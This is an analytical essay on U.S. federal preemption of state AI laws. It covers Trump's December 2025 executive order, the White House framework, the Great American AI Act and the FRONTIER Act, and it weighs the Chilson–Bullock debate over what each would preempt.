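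In Reason's *Donald Trump Tries To Override State AI Regulations via Executive Order* (2025), Chilson calls the signed order "rhetorically less polarizing and legally more watertight" than the draft. The change in rhetoric is clear. The draft was titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy" and accused Colorado of making developers "embed DEI" in their models, while the signed order has a blander title and says Colorado's law may force models to produce false results. The legal improvement is harder to find, because the draft already contained the main directives to the Justice Department, the Commerce Department and two regulatory commissions.

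Chilson discussed the order in more detail in *Raising the Cost of Bad AI Laws*, a post on his Substack newsletter, where he emphasized that it "creates no new preemption" and called it a stopgap until Congress acts. He was right, and some coverage got this wrong. Arroyo (2025), for example, in *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*, describes the order as "blocking" the enactment and enforcement of state rules.

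He also welcomed a list of exceptions that was not in the draft. Under section 8, as printed in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House's recommended legislation may not preempt otherwise lawful state laws on:

- child safety;
- AI computing and data center infrastructure, apart from generally applicable permitting reforms;
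- state governments' own purchase and use of AI;
- "other topics as shall be determined".

In Chilson's view, the list of exceptions made clear that states keep an important role, as supporters of the July moratorium had tried to explain. But the exceptions limit only the legislation the order recommends. The order does not stop the Attorney General from suing over a child-safety law or the Commerce Department from calling one onerous.

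### The order and the March comment compared

The signed order covers much of the same ground as Chilson and Smith's comment of March 2025, though often by different means:

| | Chilson and Smith, March 2025 | Executive order, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Litigation | The Attorney General supports a private dormant Commerce Clause case | A Justice Department task force challenges state AI laws on commerce, preemption or any other legal grounds |
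| Federal money | Agencies issue guidance on when state AI rules cost a state its eligibility for programs such as BEAD and CHIPS | States with "onerous" AI laws lose BEAD money not meant for building networks; agencies consider conditions on other discretionary grants |
| FTC | Comments to state legislatures on how AI bills would affect competition | A policy statement on when the FTC Act preempts state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs |
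| Legislation | Limits on developer liability, a safe harbor or a right to compute | A recommendation for one federal framework that preempts conflicting state laws, with exceptions |

The order most closely matches Chilson and Smith's proposals on litigation and broadband money. Both documents call on the FTC, but Chilson and Smith wanted advice about competition, while Trump wanted a legal theory about deception. The order omits their proposed exemption for federal contractors and faster permits for AI-friendly states. It adds a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a national disclosure standard for AI models.

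The resemblance does not show that the White House drew on the comment. Senators had already tried to use broadband money as leverage over states in June. Bullock presumes that the draft's commerce theory came from an argument Andreessen Horowitz published in September 2025. Chilson himself credited David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, with driving the effort.

### Pressure on the states

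Chilson argued that the task force could be useful even if it lost in court. He noted that the Justice Department could already sue over unlawful state laws and would still have to persuade a court each time. But a lawsuit costs a state money even when the state wins, so the task force might discourage legislators from passing AI laws at all. "That's the point," he wrote. He thinks states had until then faced almost no consequences for imposing vague or unworkable rules.

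The threat of a lawsuit discourages good laws along with bad ones. Even a state that expects to win may decide that a modest consumer protection is not worth the legal expense. The threat also puts more pressure on small states, which can afford lawyers far less easily than California can, even though under the third premise, the states to worry about are the large, strict ones.

Bullock cites an estimate that more than $21 billion of the $42.45 billion BEAD broadband program will fall into the category of funds that the executive order targets. He quotes two other analysts, Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who pointed out during the moratorium fight that small conservative states need BEAD funds, while California and New York "can afford to take a pass". The order is broader in one respect than the last Senate drafts of the moratorium, which put BEAD funds at risk only for states that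 accepted part of an extra $500 million.

It is unclear whether the administration can legally withhold the BEAD money. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island ruled against the Department of Transportation, which had required grant recipients to help enforce immigration law. The judge found that the department had exceeded its statutory authority, acted arbitrarily and violated constitutional limits on federal spending conditions. Bullock thought states could plausibly make all three arguments about BEAD but declined to predict the result. Chilson also considered the BEAD condition one of the legally riskier parts of the order, because telecommunications companies expecting the money might sue.

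Chilson and Bullock differ more on other grants. Chilson suspected that little money was involved and that agencies would stall. Bullock estimates that discretionary grants make up more than a quarter of the roughly $1 trillion in federal grants that state and local governments receive each year. Agencies could lawfully attach AI conditions to only some of that discretionary money, but even a small share would be a lot.

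Chilson and the order's critics largely agree about the FCC. Chilson called the agency a "strange place" for AI disclosure rules and questioned its legal authority. Bullock cites Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption, who concluded that using the Communications Act against state AI laws would be futile.

The FTC theory is more original. If a state requires a company's model to mislead people, and the FTC Act forbids deception, the company cannot obey both, so federal law prevails. Chilson, who had handled many deception cases at the agency, had never seen anyone use the act this way but did not think it "obviously wrong". He noted, however, that a false statement is deceptive under the act only if it is material, meaning that the customer would have acted differently if told the truth. The theory also needs a state law that requires falsehoods. If a lender adjusts a model's credit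 scores to avoid a racial disparity, the new prediction is not obviously a lie. Bullock also points out that a policy statement generally cannot preempt state law by itself, so companies would have to persuade a court to adopt its reasoning.

### The task force and the Colorado lawsuit

Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the task force in a memo to staff, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), on January 9, within the 30 days that Trump had allowed. The Commerce Department had until March 11 to publish its evaluation of state laws. Under the order, a state loses BEAD money only if Commerce has identified one of its laws as onerous, and the FCC's deadline to open its proceeding runs from the day the evaluation is published. Chilson's post says that a state could also lose BEAD money because of a task-force lawsuit, but under the order's text lawsuits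 affect only other grants. The White House later produced a legislative framework.

The first federal challenge to a state AI law after the order appears to have come in April, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI sued on April 9 to stop Colorado's SB 24-205, which was due to take effect on June 30. The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on April 24. Backing a private company's lawsuit is closer to what Chilson and Smith had proposed than to the order's plan for the department to file its own lawsuits.

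But the department's announcement relies on the Equal Protection Clause, which requires states to treat people equally under the law, and does not mention interstate commerce. The department alleges that Colorado violates the clause by making companies prevent unintentional racial and other disparities while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. A court could accept this argument without affecting SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because those laws concern safety and transparency. Such a ruling would also not decide whether a state may regulate a national AI market.

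The department did not tell Axios whether the intervention was part of the work Trump had ordered (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). In November 2026 it created another AI task force to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement against people who misuse AI (Dille, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, 2026). Trump had given the January task force, by contrast, the "sole responsibility" of challenging state laws.

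## January to December 2026: the case for a federal statute

On January 28, 2026, Chilson and officials of 42 other organizations asked Congress to preempt, for a limited time, "certain state laws and regulations specific to artificial intelligence". The signatories of the letter, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), include free-market groups and trade associations such as NetChoice and the Consumer Technology Association. (Americans for Prosperity belongs to the Koch network, the institute's main source of money.)

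The signatories do not specify which state laws they mean or how many years the preemption should last. They argue that it should be temporary because nobody fully understands the technology yet, so Congress should avoid locking in a permanent rule and use the time to write a national framework. Existing laws and federal agencies would remain in place in the meantime.

A time limit is a reasonable precaution against making bad rules permanent. But the signatories want preemption first and the framework later, so companies that prefer no framework could gain from delay. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress usually supplies a federal replacement when it preempts state law. The June and July 2026 bills included a replacement, but the White House's March proposal mostly did not.

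### The White House framework

On March 20 the White House published a four-page National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, the legislative recommendation that Trump's December order had called for. It is nonbinding, as Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026) note in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The White House wants Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". According to Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap*, which quotes much of the preemption section, states could not:

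- regulate AI development, because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon";
- unduly burden the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without AI;
- penalize developers for a "third party's unlawful conduct involving their models".

States would keep their generally applicable laws, including those that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. They would also keep control of zoning for data centers and of their own use of AI.

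Chilson (2026), in *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy*, compares the framework to a term sheet, the outline that parties to a business deal exchange before drafting a contract. He argues that critics who call it blanket preemption ignore six of its seven sections, on subjects such as child safety, fraud and energy costs. He also calls it "far more federalism-friendly than the Constitution requires". That is true but proves little, since the Constitution would let Congress preempt far more than anyone has proposed. The powers left to the states support his view better than the other six sections do, because Just Security finds that only the section on child safety would put obligations on AI developers.

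### Immunity or consistency

Some critics said the framework would give AI companies immunity, and compared it to Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Chilson calls the comparison "exactly backward". He says Section 230 limited indirect liability under existing legal theories, while the framework targets new state laws that would hold developers responsible for harms other people cause. General tort law would still apply. He writes that the purpose of preemption is consistency, not immunity.

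The framework would forbid states from making developers pay whenever somebody commits fraud with their models, and it would put no federal liability in its place. The law would be consistent across all fifty states, but only because developers would have no liability of this kind in any of them. Congress could make the law just as consistent by setting one federal standard for when a developer has to pay.

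Suppose there is no such law, and the victim of a chatbot-written scam sues the developer for ordinary negligence. Negligence law is generally applicable, so the framework seems to preserve the suit. But awarding damages arguably penalizes the developer for a third party's crime, which the framework forbids. Chilson assumes that the suit would survive. Just Security argues that the framework would override the long-standing rule that manufacturers are liable for defects that make foreseeable misuse more likely. Either reading is possible, and Congress would have to choose one when it wrote the statute.

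The critics' suspicion is understandable, because Chilson had earlier asked for something much more like immunity. In March 2025 he and Smith suggested a "negative liability" law that would have limited developers' liability for damage done by third parties. That is close to what he now says Section 230 did and the framework does not do, though he may still be right about the framework.

Republicans also disagreed about liability. Two days before the framework came out, Senator Blackburn released a draft bill with broadly similar priorities. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the bill differed from the framework on AI developers' liability and proposed to repeal Section 230.

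Just Security's best objection is to the framework's reliance on general law. It describes a strategy in which the industry tells legislators that existing law is adequate, then tells courts that it does not apply. In lawsuits over suicides and violence linked to chatbots, developers have argued that a chatbot is a service, so product liability law does not cover it. They have also argued that they owe no duty of care to users who turn to it for therapy. Chilson is not responsible for these arguments, and judges may reject them. But if the defendants win, general law will not cover the harms he expects it to cover, and the framework would limit a state's ability to fill the gap with a law about AI.

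Another problem with the "undue burden" standard is that it covers only the burden on AI and, unlike the *Pike* test, leaves out a law's local benefits. Just Security gives the example of competitors who feed their data into a shared pricing algorithm. Setting prices is lawful, so a state rule about the algorithm might count as an undue burden, even if the algorithm helps competitors coordinate in ways that antitrust law was not designed to catch.

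It is also unclear which laws are generally applicable. A requirement to audit hiring software for bias enforces a general ban on discrimination, but its text is about AI. In *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, Bullock (2025) found no court decision that does much to clarify the question and expected the answer to take years.

### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It would exempt generally applicable laws and rules on what happens after a model is deployed. It would also exempt common-law remedies, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise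 Compliance*. Those remedies include negligence suits, so the draft is clearer than the White House framework on the immunity question.

Unlike the moratorium, the draft would replace state rules with federal ones. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes the main duties. Frontier AI companies would have to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a model card describing each new model's capabilities, limitations and test results. They would also have to report serious incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves). Licensed private auditors would regularly evaluate whether each company's precautions were adequate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would become a quasi-regulatory agency with $100 million a year and write the detailed rules for auditors.

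Bullock thinks this is the best federal framework for frontier AI proposed to that point, though he opposes the draft as written. His reason is that states lack the staff and expertise to make such rules work. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a cursory safety framework, and California has no realistic way to demand a better one. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could set a minimum standard for these frameworks. In Illinois, AI companies will pay their own auditors, and the state's law gives no agency explicit power to write rules that stop auditors from competing to be lenient. This is a better argument for a federal statute than the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, because it would hold even if all fifty states passed identical laws.

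The federal duties also have gaps. A company that hired an auditor and opened its records might not have to do anything about the auditor's findings. The whistleblower section protects only employees who report violations of federal law, although a company could create serious dangers without breaking federal law.

### The dispute over one word

Bullock mainly objects to what he calls "sweeping" preemption. Chilson considers the same preemption clause "extremely narrow", and replied to Bullock in *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, in his newsletter Out of Control. Both want Congress to act, partly because the executive branch had acted without it. In June, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public.

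Bullock starts from the phrase "specifically regulating", which no existing preemption statute uses. He concedes that it is narrower than "relating to", the phrase in some other statutes. But he expects judges to look at what a state law does as well as what its text mentions. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted a California ban on selling certain pig meat, because the ban in effect controlled how slaughterhouses operated. By the same reasoning, a state law that companies could realistically obey only by changing how they develop AI would probably be preempted, even if it was presented as regulating deployment.

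Chilson replies that Bullock keeps writing "AI development" where the draft says "artificial intelligence *model*" development. The draft defines a model as "the set of parameter values or weights" that a computer learns from training data. An AI system, such as a chatbot or a hiring tool, is a product built on a model. State laws often use "developer" for anyone who builds a system, and most of those businesses don't train their own models. The draft treats making a model available for use or for combination with other software as deployment, which states may regulate, so they may generally regulate building an app on a model.

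The texts partly support Chilson. Bullock quotes the clause and the definition of development in full, so he has not overlooked the word. But one of his examples is a Texas law against developing AI *systems* meant to produce illegal deepfakes or child sexual abuse material, and the draft explicitly preserves state rules on systems. It might stop Texas from enforcing that law only when someone trains or fine-tunes a model for that purpose.

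Chilson's reading has its own weak point, because the definition of a model has no minimum size. A small vendor that trains a program to score résumés sets weights by machine learning, so it develops a model too, although Chilson emphasizes that frontier models cost hundreds of millions of dollars and that only a few companies make them. This matters for Colorado, which has replaced its 2024 AI law with SB 189, a milder law on automated decisions. Chilson writes that most developers affected by SB 189 are not model developers. That may be true of companies that build on somebody else's chatbot, but it is doubtful for makers of hiring and lending software who train their own scoring models.

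The two readings give these results for three kinds of state law:

| State law | Chilson's reading | Bullock's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier-model transparency (California SB 53) | Preempted | Preempted |
| Automated hiring decisions (Colorado SB 189) | Mostly survives | Almost certainly preempted |
| Chatbot disclosure (Utah SB 149) | Survives | Probably survives |

SB 53 is the easy case, since it regulates how companies assess models for catastrophic risk, and the federal duties would replace it.

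Whether a hiring duty survives preemption should depend on who has the duty. An employer can tell an applicant about an automated decision without changing the model, so that duty should survive even under Bullock's test. A vendor's duty to give its customers documentation takes effect when it supplies the tool, which looks like deployment. A duty to change the training data would be preempted under either reading if the vendor trains its own model. Bullock's "almost certainly" is therefore too strong for the statute as a whole, and Chilson underestimates how many vendors the clause could protect.

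Neither man discusses Utah's disclosure rule, which a business can obey by adding a line of text to its chatbot. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concludes that the draft would not affect laws on commercial chatbot interactions. The 2025 moratorium would probably have voided the Utah rule, so the draft is much narrower.

Child-safety rules for chatbots are a harder case. Bullock thinks companies might be able to satisfy some of them only through training, and gives Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act as an example. Chilson is more persuasive on this law, which requires disclosures, protocols for users who mention suicide, and protections for minors. He points out that an operator can provide all of these with filters, instructions to the model, parental controls and human reviewers.

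Even on Chilson's reading, the draft's preemption clause covers more than the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. He accepts that parts of California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish a summary of their training data, probably regulate model development. The office of Trahan, one of the draft's sponsors, agreed that it would preempt that law, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Bullock had written that many opponents would drop their objections if the clause clearly reached only the three frontier laws.

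### How many state bills regulate models?

Truth on the Market's *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble* summarizes an International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) survey of state AI bills. Roughly three-quarters of the bills focus on uses of AI, not on how developers design or build models. ICLE concludes that a federal law limited to models would leave most state AI legislation in place.

This supports Chilson against critics who fear that preemption would wipe out state AI law. But ICLE adds that a bill's label can mislead. For example, a fraud statute that makes developers jointly liable for misuse looks like a rule on conduct but forces them to change how they build models. Bullock expects courts to reason similarly, though ICLE, unlike him, thinks fears about preemption are exaggerated.

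The survey also weakens the patchwork argument. If three-quarters of the bills would survive preemption, most of the patchwork would too. The January letter stressed the burden on startups, but most startups build products on other companies' models, as Chilson's reply to Bullock implies. Preempting only model regulation would do little for them directly. A law broad enough to reduce the burden on startups would have to override state rules on hiring, lending and chatbots, which Chilson says the draft leaves alone.

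*How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), a brief from Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticizes the split between development and deployment from the other direction. Developers control the training data, fine-tuning and safety techniques, so a state that can regulate only deployers may have to penalize an employer for a bias that only the developer can remove. The objection is sound where the flaw is in the model itself, though general discrimination and product liability law might still give the developer some reason to fix it.

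### The FRONTIER Act

More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the draft's preemption clause, according to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. In late July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its preemption section is limited to catastrophic risk and covers what developers disclose, how outsiders audit them, and which incidents they report. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a frontier model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

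The bill would still preempt California's SB 53. Colorado's SB 189 would survive, because discrimination in hiring is not a catastrophic risk in this sense, and so would Utah's chatbot rule. Most of AB 2013 would probably survive too, since it requires training-data summaries for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. The bill also expressly preserves state laws that protect minors from harms caused by AI systems, which should settle the argument about Idaho.

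But the preemption section has no expiry date, whereas the draft's clause would have lapsed after three years. The bill would override fewer state laws than the draft, but for longer. The January letter's signatories wanted preemption to be temporary to avoid locking in a permanent outcome, and that reasoning counts against this part of the bill.

The word "new" may also cause trouble in the bill, which bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three subjects. "New" could mean obligations beyond the federal ones, or obligations that states create after the bill passes. Under the second reading, SB 53 and its counterparts would stay in force alongside the federal rules. Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), so the sponsors presumably intend the first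 reading. They could prevent a lawsuit by defining the word.

The federal duties would increase with a company's size. All frontier developers would publish reports on new models and report serious incidents. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit of whether they follow it. Licensed auditors would judge whether the very largest developers' precautions are adequate. States would lose the power to write the rules, but their attorneys general could opt in to enforce the federal duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

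The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on that ground. That would address Chilson's complaint that the White House had blocked model releases "opaquely and unpredictably", at least where the stated reason was an imminent catastrophe.

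King reports that Bullock, who had called the June draft "net-negative as written", described the FRONTIER Act as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill still preempts state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

### After the November elections

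LegiScan lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with a second referral to the Science Committee. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Democrats will then control both chambers, as Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) report in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. Supporters of preemption will probably have to concede more, because Democrats can insist on stronger federal duties in return. But Trump can veto whatever they pass. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, hopes that the threat of a veto will lead to light-touch regulation. It could just as easily lead to no statute, in which case state laws would stay in force unless a court blocked them. New York's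 amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, before the new Congress meets.
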